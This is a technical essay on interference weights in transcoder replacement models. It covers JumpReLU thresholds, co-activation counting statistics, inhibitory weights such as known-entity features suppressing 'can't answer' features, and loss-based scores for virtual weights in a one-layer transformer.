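Theorists usually want a guarantee that holds for every input, which is much harder to provide. If at most $k$ features are active, each with an activation of at most 1, the interference on any target is at most $k$ times the largest overlap. Shi and colleagues use this bound as a simple test of whether a code is safe. For 88 features and a largest overlap of 0.12, the bound is 10.6, over ten times the real signal in the example. Thresholds can work well without such a guarantee because 88 features are extremely unlikely to all interfere strongly with the same target and with the same sign.

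The survey by Shi and his co-authors also compares ways of reading the features back. A single linear map that is accurate for every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for a sparse set of features to explain the whole vector needs a width roughly proportional to $k$, given suitable feature directions. A transcoder's encoder with ReLU or JumpReLU instead computes each feature's input separately and applies a cutoff, so it can't adjust for another feature that already explains the input.

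Some errors cannot be corrected by any decoder. If three features with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, just as if none were active, so the information is lost before the threshold applies.

Noise can also build up from layer to layer. In the worked example, if the 210 features that falsely pass a threshold of 0.6 write to the stream at that strength, they would nearly double the interference variance for the features that read it next. Even more of those features would then fire by mistake.

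The theory of computation in superposition studies how networks can prevent this. Its standard problem is to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than pairs. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and co-authors (2024) in which each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of $-1$. The bias cancels the interference from a single active input, so a neuron fires only when two or more of its inputs are active. A different pair can also make a neuron fire, so the output for a given pair averages over all the neurons that read both inputs in that pair, which reduces the remaining interference.

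To run many such steps in a row, Hänni and his co-authors insert a correction layer after each one to round the values back towards 0 or 1. They sketch a proof that, on nearly all inputs, the resulting network can imitate a circuit of width $n$ with about $n^{2/3}k^2$ neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, and twice the depth. Adler and Shavit (2024) found a construction that avoids accumulated error altogether when at most two inputs are active.

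Rounding removes any error below one half, but this depends on the correct values being 0 or 1. Transcoder features have continuous activations. JumpReLU sets a value that should be 0 back to 0, but it can't correct a 2.15 that should be 2.0.

### Active targets and output logits

A threshold does not protect a target that is already active, because JumpReLU then passes the whole pre-activation through and interference changes the output by its full amount. In the worked example, the typical error is 0.147, or 7% of an activation of 2.

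To find how much one source contributes to a target's activation, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* removes its input and applies the activation function again:

$$\Delta a_t = a_t - \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(h_t - a_s V_{st}\big).$$

If a JumpReLU target has a threshold of 0.6 and a source adds 0.1, the source's effect depends on the target's pre-activation. At 0.5, the target is inactive with or without the source, so $\Delta a_t$ is 0. At 2.0, removing the source lowers the activation to 1.9, so $\Delta a_t$ is 0.1. At 0.65, removing the source lowers the pre-activation to 0.55 and switches the target off, so $\Delta a_t$ is 0.65, more than six times the source's contribution. With a ReLU and a bias of $-0.6$, this last change would be only 0.05. JumpReLU avoids shrinking real values, but it makes a target very sensitive when its input is near the threshold.

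Output logits have no threshold. Softmax converts them all into positive probabilities, so interference on a logit always changes the prediction by some amount. Only contributions from other paths can counteract it.

How much this changes a token's probability depends on how probable the token already was. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. If the other paths have reduced its probability to one in a million, the interference raises it to about seven in a million, which hardly matters. If its probability was 10%, the same interference raises it to 45%. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is closer to the first case. Attention scores pass through a softmax too, so interference there also acts without crossing a threshold.

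### The threshold belongs to the transcoder

The thresholds discussed so far are parameters of a transcoder. The MLP that it imitates may deal with interference in a different way.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute every pairwise AND of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. The networks usually had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. The theoretical constructions connect each neuron to a small share of the inputs, but the trained networks connected every neuron to every input, and every neuron contributed to every output. The input weights took only two values, around 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and $-0.25$ for the rest, in no visible pattern.

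For any pair of inputs, these weights divide the neurons into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, group C has the negative weight for both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. With a small positive bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the average outputs of the groups combine as

$$4\,(A + C - B_1 - B_2),$$

which is 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise. By Newgas's formula, the noise in a single neuron's input has a standard deviation of about 0.26 when three inputs are active. A neuron in group A outputs only 0.25 when both of its inputs are on, so one neuron alone is nearly useless. The network gets a usable answer by averaging over hundreds of them, and the variance of the error falls in proportion to the number of neurons.

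Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own, the trained network kept the dense arrangement. When inputs were less sparse, with ten or more active at a time, the networks began to learn cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs. The training objective also matters. Shi and colleagues report a related experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to twice as many features. When the loss penalized large errors heavily, each feature used only 5 to 7 neurons. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. Trained networks can therefore form sparse circuits, but do not do so reliably.

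If real MLPs resemble Newgas's networks, interference enters many neurons on every token and mostly averages out. A transcoder that copies the result could still show a feature as completely inactive. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, similarly expects that when a feature spread over ten neurons is active, all ten respond to small changes in their inputs, including changes caused by other features that share them. An MLP would then let through some interference that the transcoder blocks.

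Olah also built a case in which the inactivity of transcoder features is plainly misleading. The original network computes the absolute value of each input, using one ReLU for positive values and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated example, with the first three inputs set to 1 and the others to 0. The transcoder learned a new feature that detected this example and produced the whole output for it. Its features for the three individual inputs shifted so that they were inactive on the example, even though the original network still used its ordinary units for those inputs.

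A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In Olah's example, this removed the memorising feature, although the three ordinary features were still slightly inaccurate. He doesn't recommend a perfect match, since part of a real MLP's Jacobian probably comes from superposition.

Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to a real model, 18L, and to a version of it rebuilt from CLT features for a given prompt. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Another difficulty is that a CLT can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model of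 logical operations with a known circuit, that a CLT can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections and still reproduce the behaviour. A feature in the middle of such a chain could be inactive or missing in the CLT even though the original model depends on it.

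## Counting the connections that are never used

Whichever of the two reasons keeps a positive weight unused, its source and target features are never active on the same token. Running a transcoder over a body of text is therefore enough to count the unused connections, without measuring any effect on the model's output. The count is hard to interpret, because in a large dictionary most pairs of features would never be active together in that text even if they fired at random.

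### The procedure

1. Choose the features. The largest 18L dictionary has about 47 trillion pairs, so it is more practical to sample some features and follow all of their connections.
2. Choose the text.
3. Run the model and the transcoder over the text, and add one to a pair's counter each time both features are active on the same token.
4. Sort the pairs into bins by virtual weight.
5. For each bin, report the used share, which is the percentage of pairs with a counter above zero. If a bin holds 2,000 pairs and 90 of them co-activated at least once, its used share is 4.5%.

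The count depends on the text sampled. A connection between two features for Python code will look unused in a sample of novels. *Circuit Insights* (2025) raises the same concern about TWERA, which depends on the dataset that supplies the co-activation statistics.

The count also depends on how "active" and "never" are defined. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, an early open model from OpenAI. For several measures, they counted a feature as active only if it reached at least 20% of its highest activation. They treated a pair as never firing together if it did so 10 times or fewer. Such strict rules filter out weak and accidental co-activations, but also make more connections look unused. Their sample of 10 million tokens produced about 3 trillion activation values, too many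 to store, so they processed the text in small batches and kept only running totals.

### Anthropic's count

Ameisen and colleagues applied this procedure to features that activate on addition prompts and appear in pruned attribution graphs, which keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They sampled 1,000 of these features, with each layer equally represented. They computed virtual weights and co-activation statistics for all input and output connections of the sampled features, using about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data.

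Most weights were small, and in many of the bins that held them, fewer than 10% of the weights were used. Large negative weights were also often unused, as one would expect if they keep their targets inactive. Most strikingly, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights were unused, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile.

Weights above that percentile are the largest one in a million. The CLTs for 18L ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features, so 1,000 features would have between about 280 million and 9.4 billion connections. Between a few hundred and several thousand weights would therefore be above the percentile, and a researcher who sorted the connections by size would see them first.

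*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original appendix gives the model as 18L, which is probably correct.

Ameisen's team called the result only suggestive, because their sample may have missed the tokens on which some of these connections matter. This is a particular concern for features chosen from addition graphs, because the addition prompts have the form "calc: 36+59=", which is probably rare in ordinary training text. Two features that work together on sums might therefore never co-activate in the sample. One could test this by running the same features on the 10,000 addition prompts that the team used elsewhere and looking for pairs that co-activate there but not in the sample of 150 million tokens.

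### What chance predicts

Ameisen and colleagues don't say which dictionary they used for the count. If it was the largest, with 88 of 10 million features active on a token, the average feature fires on 8.8 tokens in a million, or about 1,320 times in the whole sample. Two independent features with that firing rate would be expected to co-activate

$$150{,}000{,}000 \times (8.8 \times 10^{-6})^2 \approx 0.012$$

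times. About 99% of such pairs would never co-activate, even if nothing kept them apart.

We can reach nearly the same figure without assuming independence. On each of its 1,320 tokens, the average feature is active alongside about 87 others. Even if these were different features every time, it would co-activate with only about 115,000 of the 9.4 million features in other layers, or 1.2%. At least 98.8% of its connections are therefore unused, whatever their weights.

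Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, checked a general version of this arithmetic. They trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. When $k$ of $p$ features are active on each token, the average pair should co-activate on a fraction

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{p(p-1)}$$

of tokens, and their measurements followed this closely once they left out features that never fired. This agreement doesn't show that features fire independently. Each token supplies $k(k-1)/2$ active pairs no matter which features they are, so correlations can't change the average. They can only change how the co-activations are distributed. Since related features account for many of them, fewer are left for unrelated pairs, and a typical unrelated pair should co-activate even less often than the average suggests.

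The formula also shows that a small dictionary is much easier to test. With 40 of 16,384 features active, the main setting in Costa and Tolooshams's experiments, the average pair should co-activate about 870 times in 150 million tokens, so a count of zero would be surprising.

Low used shares among the small weights in 18L therefore need no special explanation. Even a feature that fires on 39 tokens in a million, more than four times the average rate, would have a used share of about 5% if its partners fired independently at the average rate.

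The same caution applies to the largest weights. Suppose 60% of the weights in the top bin are unused, compared with 99% expected by chance. The used share is then 40%, which is 40 times the 1% expected by chance. This would suggest that a large weight is a useful but unreliable sign of a real connection.

### What zero co-activations rule out

Even when a count of zero is unsurprising, it can show that one feature does not regularly activate the other, though it may not show that the two are active together less often than chance would predict.

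If a pair of features co-activates on a fraction $q$ of tokens, the probability of seeing no co-activations in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-q)^N$. This probability falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/N$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. If we see no co-activations in 150 million tokens, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 50 million.

The same rule is more useful when applied only to the tokens on which the source is active. An average feature has 1,320 of these, so the target is active on at most about $3/1{,}320$ of them, or one in 440. If the source activated the target 1% of the time, we would expect about 13 co-activations, and a count of zero would be very unlikely. But if the connection mattered on only one in 10,000 of the source's activations, the sample would miss it about 88% of the time. For a source that fired only 30 times, the upper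 limit is about 10%, which rules out very little.

These limits assume that each token is an independent test, but features often fire repeatedly within a document. A chess feature might fire 50 times in one article. If all 1,320 activations came from 40 documents, the sample might be closer to 40 independent tests than to 1,320. We could then say only that the pair co-activates in at most about 7% of documents where the source appears. Recording how many documents a feature appears in, as well as how many tokens it fires on, is therefore worthwhile.

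### Choosing pairs that the sample can test

To decide whether a bin has an unusual number of unused weights, we need to know how many chance would produce. If the source and target fire independently at rates $p_s$ and $p_t$, the probability that they co-activate at least once in $N$ tokens is approximately

$$1 - e^{-N p_s p_t}.$$

The average of this value over all pairs in a bin is the used share that chance predicts. Each bin needs its own calculation because firing rates may differ between bins. For example, features with long encoder or decoder vectors tend to have large weights to everything. If those features also fire rarely, the top bin will contain many unused weights for that reason alone.

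The table shows what a sample of 150 million tokens can reveal about two independent features that fire equally often.

| Firing rate of each feature | Expected co-activations | Chance of none | Tokens needed to expect three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.00015 | 99.99% | 3 trillion |
| 8.8 in a million | 0.012 | 99% | 39 billion |
| 50 in a million | 0.38 | 69% | 1.2 billion |
| 141 in a million | 3 | 5% | 150 million |
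| 500 in a million | 37.5 | practically zero | 12 million |

One reasonable rule is to test only pairs with at least three expected co-activations, because a count of zero would then occur by chance at most 5% of the time. If both features fire equally often, each must fire on about 1.4 tokens in 10,000, which is 16 times the average rate in the largest 18L dictionary. The expected count depends on the product of the two rates, so we can also test a rare feature against a common one. For example, we can test a source with the average rate if its target fires on at least about one token in 440.

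A 5% error rate is too high for a search across millions of pairs. Among a million independent pairs with three expected co-activations each, about 50,000 would have none by chance. To reduce this to about one pair, we would need nearly 14 expected co-activations per pair, which corresponds to firing rates of about 3 in 10,000 for both features.

Restricting the test to frequent features leaves most of the graph untested, and the results may not apply to rare features. Enlarging the sample avoids this problem, but testing pairs of average features would require about 260 times as much text as Ameisen and colleagues used.

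A larger sample also makes "used at least once" a weaker criterion. With 39 billion tokens, 95% of independent pairs with average firing rates would co-activate at least once by chance. The used share would rise to nearly 100% even though the model's weights were the same. For large samples, comparing the number of co-activations with the number expected by chance is better than only checking whether there were any.

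### Counts on open models

No one seems to have published a count for an open model that repeats Anthropic's procedure with a transcoder and reports what share of the virtual weights of each size is used. The closest count comes from Balcells and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features per layer. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, at least 96% of feature pairs counted as never firing together in a sample of 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the figure fell to 86%.

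A pair counted as used only if its features co-activated more than 10 times. This meant at least 5.5 co-activations per million tokens in the smaller sample, but only 1.1 per million in the larger one. About a tenth of all pairs changed from unused to used only because the sample was bigger.

Balcells's team also compared 10 million tokens with 100 million and found a 97.7% overlap in the pairs with an undefined correlation, which they interpreted as pairs that never co-activated. But in the usual formula, a correlation is undefined only when one of the two variables never changes, so the overlap may mostly reflect features that never fired. It is therefore weak evidence that 10 million tokens are enough to identify unused connections. They also didn't sort pairs by virtual weight, so their results can't be used to tell whether large weights are used more often than small ones.

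Costa and Tolooshams did relate weights to joint activity, although only within a single layer. They defined the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the inner product of the two decoder vectors, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of tokens on which both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations on those tokens. If the features never co-activate, their effective interference is zero however much their directions overlap. The researchers call a large overlap with almost no co-activation "unrealized overlap".

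They also took the inner product of each feature's encoder vector with the decoder vectors of the other features. Virtual weights are the same kind of inner product, but these are between features in the same layer, where no connection is needed. For pairs that were often and strongly active together, the products were concentrated near zero, which fits the idea that training mainly removes interference between features that co-activate. In another comparison, the total squared overlap between decoder vectors increased during training, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. Neither result measures what share of large weights is never used.

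The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* trains a mask that keeps or removes each virtual weight between features in Pythia-70m, a six-layer open model. The version it examines has a median of about 100 connections per active feature. That is how many connections the training method kept, so it doesn't show how many of the original weights were unused. To save memory in larger models, the post suggests using co-activation statistics to choose about 1,000 candidate connections per feature before training the mask. The sampling problem applies there too, because a shortlist based on too little text would permanently exclude connections between rare features.

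Results from very small models are hard to compare with these counts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that only about 5% of the virtual weights in a one-layer model had no measured effect on the output. But that model's transcoder has just 4,096 features, and many of the weights lead directly to logits, which have no threshold.

### Connections between token positions

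Even with unlimited text, a same-token count would leave out connections that attention carries from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate such connections with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Features active on "Digital" contribute, through attention heads, to features at the end of the prompt that prepare the model to write a D. The source and target are active on different tokens, so the count does not include this use of the connection.

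The zero is still correct for the plain virtual weight, but it doesn't show that the two features are unconnected. The connection through attention has its own weight, which is the product of the source's decoder vector, the matrix that the attention head applies to the information it moves, and the target's encoder vector. The connection's effect on a prompt also depends on how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's.

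*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature for newlines in code that depends on this kind of input. Attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");" provides evidence that the text is code. A newline and "public" are different tokens and can never occupy the same position, so a same-token count would always give zero for "public" and this feature, even though "public" helps activate it.

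To include these connections, we can replace the source's activation at the target's position with the amount that attention brings there. The study of the one-layer model does this for tokens. For a source feature $s$ and an attention head $h$, the corresponding quantity at position $q$ would be

$$m_s^{(h)}(q) = \sum_{k \le q} A^{(h)}_{qk}\, a_s(k),$$

where $a_s(k)$ is the source's activation at position $k$ and $A^{(h)}_{qk}$ is the attention from position $q$ to position $k$. If the source has activation 4 at one earlier position and the head gives that position 25% of its attention, the head brings forward an activation of 1.

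A pair would then count as used when this value exceeds a cutoff and the target is active at $q$. The cutoff is necessary because softmax gives every available position at least a little attention. Without it, a source anywhere earlier in the context would count as active, and almost any two features that appeared in the right order in the same document would seem connected. Each head also needs its own count, since the same two features can have a large weight through one head and almost none through another.

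## Negative weights that keep a feature switched off

Two features may also never fire together because one suppresses the other. The weight between them then looks unused, even though it keeps the suppressed feature off.

Suppose a target has a threshold of 1.0 and no bias, and its other inputs on some token add up to 1.4, so it would normally fire. A source with activation 2 and a weight of −0.5 to the target contributes −1.0, which lowers the target's pre-activation to 0.4, so the target outputs zero. If this happens whenever the source is active, the two features never co-activate. ERA and TWERA, which multiply virtual weights by co-activation statistics, are then zero, so a filter based on either score would delete the weight.

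Now suppose the target's other inputs add up to only 0.3. The same source lowers the pre-activation to −0.7, but the target would have been inactive anyway, so the weight has no effect. The co-activation count is zero in both cases.

The sign and size of a negative weight don't show whether it keeps a feature switched off or is only interference. Training leaves features that never occur together free to overlap, and the largest of these overlaps tend to be negative. A large negative weight between a feature for Arabic and one for Korean may therefore be a harmless result of the two languages rarely appearing together. But an equally large negative weight between two other features may be the reason they never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filters based on co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory weights like this one, and that TWERA does not handle inhibition well.

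### Removing the weight and checking the threshold again

We can separate the two cases with the calculation from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that removes a source's contribution and applies the activation function again: $\Delta a_t = a_t - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(h_t - a_s V_{st})$.

In the first case, the target is inactive with the weight and reaches 1.4 without it, so $\Delta a_t = 0 - 1.4 = -1.4$. In the second case, the target is inactive with or without the weight, so $\Delta a_t = 0$.

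A simpler linear method estimates the effect as $a_s V_{st}$ if the target is active and zero if it is inactive. The table compares the two methods for a target with a threshold of 1.0.

| Source's contribution | Pre-activation without it | Pre-activation with it | Exact effect | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
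| +0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| +3.0 | −1.8 | 1.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 |

The linear estimate is right when the target is active both with and without the source. It misses every case where the source switches the target off. It can also be too low or too high when the source switches the target on.

The exact test is practical because an inactive source has zero effect and needs no calculation. In the one-layer model, only two of the 5,120 possible inputs are active at each position, one for the token and one for the position itself. With 4,096 target features, this leaves 8,192 direct weights to test at each position instead of about 21 million. The researchers could therefore run the test over about 537 million tokens.

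The test has to include inactive targets, because they are the ones a source may be suppressing. This takes much more compute in a large dictionary. In the largest 18L dictionary, the 88 features active on an average token form fewer than 4,000 pairs with each other, but about 410 million pairs with all the features in later layers.

The test can also miss suppression by several sources together. Suppose two sources each contribute −1.0 to a target that would otherwise reach 1.4. The pre-activation is −0.6, and removing either source raises it only to 0.4, which is still below the threshold. Both weights get a score of zero, even though together they keep the target off. We can catch this by removing both sources and then adding each back on its own, which lowers the target from 1.4 to 0.4 and switches it off.

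### How whitespace tokens suppress a newline feature

The newline feature in the one-layer model depends on negative weights. It fires on newlines and, weakly, on some whitespace tokens. Its direct weights seem to contradict this, because the strongest negative ones come from whitespace tokens and the weight from the newline token is among many weak positive ones.

The feature's largest positive weights come from token positions, but their input nearly cancels against position input that arrives through attention, so together the two act as a roughly constant bias. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* compares the two inputs at every position in 271 contexts, including 151 in which the feature was active. The fitted line has a slope of −0.993, meaning that each additional unit of direct input comes with almost one unit less through attention, and it explains about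 91% of the variance ($r^2 = 0.912$).

The remaining input comes through attention to earlier code tokens such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this input, so it can't explain why the feature prefers newlines. The feature prefers them because the negative weights from whitespace tokens raise how much attention input it needs to fire.

For example, suppose the feature has an effective threshold of 3 and receives 4 through attention in a block of declarations. On a newline token with a direct weight of 0.2, the total is 4.2 and the feature fires. On a tab with a direct weight of −2, the total is 2 and the feature stays off. It would need to receive more than 5 through attention to fire on the tab.

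Co-activation scores would rank the whitespace weights low, because the feature fires weakly or not at all on those tokens. When the researchers ranked the weights by their effect on the model's output or its loss, the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight were at the top.

Negative weights account for about 30% of the total effectiveness of all the virtual weights in this model. This share includes weights that lower the scores of output tokens, where no threshold is involved, so it doesn't measure how often one feature switches another off.

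### Known entities and "can't answer" features

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppression between features helps determine whether the model answers a question. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in which features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features, which are active when the model says it lacks the information to respond.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. The "can't answer" features receive input from features that fire on almost any chat prompt, so they seem to be active by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features for known entities and known answers are active here, and the "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive.

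An attribution graph for the Jordan prompt would normally leave out the inactive features, so it wouldn't show why the model didn't refuse. Ameisen's team found these features by comparing the two prompts and looking at features that were active on at least one. Researchers can then add a candidate feature to the graph for the prompt where it is inactive and see which inputs suppress it.

Interventions broadly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, or sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes led to uncertain answers such as "Hypothetical". However, the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

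A feature may be active on one prompt and inactive on another only because it gets more positive input on the first, so a difference between two prompts isn't enough to show suppression. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is told to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replies that it doesn't know, although it answers correctly without the role. Features for role-playing as a child increase the activation of "I don't know" features, so the difference comes at least partly from added excitation. In the Batkin and Jordan prompts, both effects are present, since the unfamiliar name adds excitation and the familiar one adds suppression. Comparing prompts gives a list of candidate negative weights, and the threshold test can then show which of them matter.

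### How much one feature contributes

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found related features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders to identify features that distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering with these features made the model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

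However, steering can push a feature far beyond its normal values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering with the published unknown-entity feature and raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the feature to a high value within its natural range, and only at the entity's last token, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

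They also tested the known-entity feature on 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. The model declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often for the unknown entities. If this feature were the main suppressor, copying its value from the unknown-entity question to the known-entity question should make the model decline the known-entity question too. This reproduced only 5% of the difference. Copying the value in the other direction removed about 20%.

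Neither effect was clearly different from zero. Adding the feature had the larger effect, as we would expect if several features can each partly suppress refusal on their own, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. Che and Li note more generally that removing one component may change little when others carry the same information. Their experiments changed whole features rather than single virtual weights, and used a different model, so they don't refute the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the results make it unwise to attribute the suppression to one known-entity feature.

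Models may also differ in whether they answer or refuse by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 296 questions about facts from before its training cutoff. It got 156 of them wrong but refused none. It refused only questions about later events. This model seems to answer by default, even when it doesn't know the fact, so researchers can't assume that known-entity features suppress refusal in every model.

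### Searching millions of inactive features

Comparing prompts works when a researcher already suspects what kind of feature is being suppressed. Otherwise, the researcher has to search all the inactive features, and the replacement model for a large language model can have tens of millions of them.

Listing the inputs to one inactive feature is easy. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces circuits in image-generating models by splitting a target feature's pre-activation into contributions from earlier features. This works even when the target is inactive, because the pre-activation still shows how far the target is from firing and which earlier features are suppressing it.

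A single backward pass through the model gives all the contributions to one target, including those that arrive through attention. Each target needs its own pass, so checking many targets is slow. Mazur and colleagues need about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU to build a graph with up to 1,000 passes. At that rate, checking 10 million inactive features on a single prompt would take about nine months.

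Checking only the direct weights takes much less compute, since it needs just inner products. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning they would fire if one active feature were removed. For direct weights, this means applying the threshold test to the 410 million pairs per token. Testing active features two at a time, to find shared suppression, would take about 28 times as many tests.

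Many of the results would be accidental. In the earlier example with 88 active sources and 10 million targets, chance weights wrongly activated about nine features per token at a threshold of 0.7. Under the same assumptions, each token has about 110 pairs in which a negative chance weight is the only thing keeping the target off. The weight does affect that token, but only by cancelling other interference.

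Repetition can help separate these accidents from consistent suppression. In the same example, even a chance weight of −0.08 would keep its target off on fewer than one in a million of the tokens where its source is active. A pair that passes the test many times is therefore unlikely to be an accident of this kind. The distinction is less clear in real text, where the same groups of features are often active together and could repeat the same accident. It is even harder to make for rare features, because a connection that matters may have only one or two chances to pass the test.

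## Measuring a weight's effect on the output and the loss

The threshold test shows whether a weight changes a feature's activation, but not whether the change reaches the model's output or whether it makes the output better or worse. Turner, Wu and Batson measured both in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and their results are the strongest evidence so far that a trained language model contains interference weights. Earlier evidence came from toy networks or from co-activation counts, which can't show that a weight does harm.

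### One layer written out as 331 million weights

The model is a one-layer transformer with a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, an MLP of 1,024 neurons and about 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out the layers that rescale the residual stream, so the model's virtual weights are exact. They then trained a transcoder with 4,096 JumpReLU features to imitate the MLP.

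This let them rewrite the whole model as connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits. The source of a connection can be a feature, any of the 4,096 tokens or any of the 1,024 positions. Some connections run through an attention head, whose QK (query-key) matrices determine how much it attends to each position and whose OV (output-value) matrices determine what it carries over from there. The number of units at each end and the number of heads determine the sizes of the six families of connections.

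| Family | What one weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | The current token or position to an output token | 21 million |
| Tokens → features | The current token or position to a feature | 21 million |
| Features → logits | A feature to an output token | 17 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | An attended token or position to an output token, through one head | 84 million |
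| Tokens → OV → features | An attended token or position to a feature, through one head | 84 million |
| QK | Two tokens or positions, to help set one head's attention score | 105 million |

There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters. They all come from those same parameters, so they aren't independent, and deleting one doesn't correspond to any simple edit of the original transformer. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original because the researchers add the transcoder's error back in at each token, but they don't score this error term.

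### Effectiveness

Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's output with a weight and its output without it. If the weight contributes $a_j$ to the logit of each output token $j$, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the text. The variance is across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability $p$ the model gives it. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance is correctly zero. The result is in nats, the same unit as the loss, so scores from different families are comparable.

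For a weight $w$ that leads to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. For the current token, $s$ is 1. For a feature it is the feature's activation, and for a connection through attention it is the attention that the head pays to the source token. A large weight can still score close to zero if its target is very improbable whenever its source is active.

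This version takes little compute because the expectation doesn't contain $w$. One pass through the text gives the average for every source and target, and multiplying by $w^2/2$ then gives every score.

The other families need more calculation. For a weight into a feature, the researchers use the threshold test to find the change in the feature's activation, then work out how that change affects the logits. Removing a QK weight moves some attention from one position to others, which has no effect if all of those positions contribute the same thing. The QK estimate is the roughest of the six, and it assumes that the same features stay active and that repeated appearances of a token in the context are independent.

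### Helpfulness

Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't distinguish a useful weight from a harmful one. Helpfulness can, because it is the average rise in loss when a weight is removed. For a weight to logit $j$, with $t$ as the correct next token, it is exactly

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 when $j$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. If the weight is positive, the logarithm increases the loss, because raising one token's probability lowers all the others. The second term reduces the loss when the raised token is correct.

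Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token that is never correct. If the token has a probability of 0.001 with the weight in place, removing the weight changes the loss by

$$\ln\!\big(1 - 0.001 \times (1 - e^{-2})\big) \approx -0.0009,$$

so the weight costs about 0.0009 nats each time. If the token has a probability of 0.1, the same weight costs about 0.09 nats, roughly 100 times as much. The table compares this with the case where the token is correct exactly as often as the model predicts.

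| Token's probability | Effectiveness | Helpfulness if never correct | Helpfulness if correct as often as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | −0.0009 | +0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | −0.009 | +0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.09 | +0.11 |

In each row, a weight with the same effectiveness can be harmful or helpful, depending on how often its target token is correct. At a probability of 0.1, the token only has to be correct more than about 4.5% of the time for the weight to help on average.

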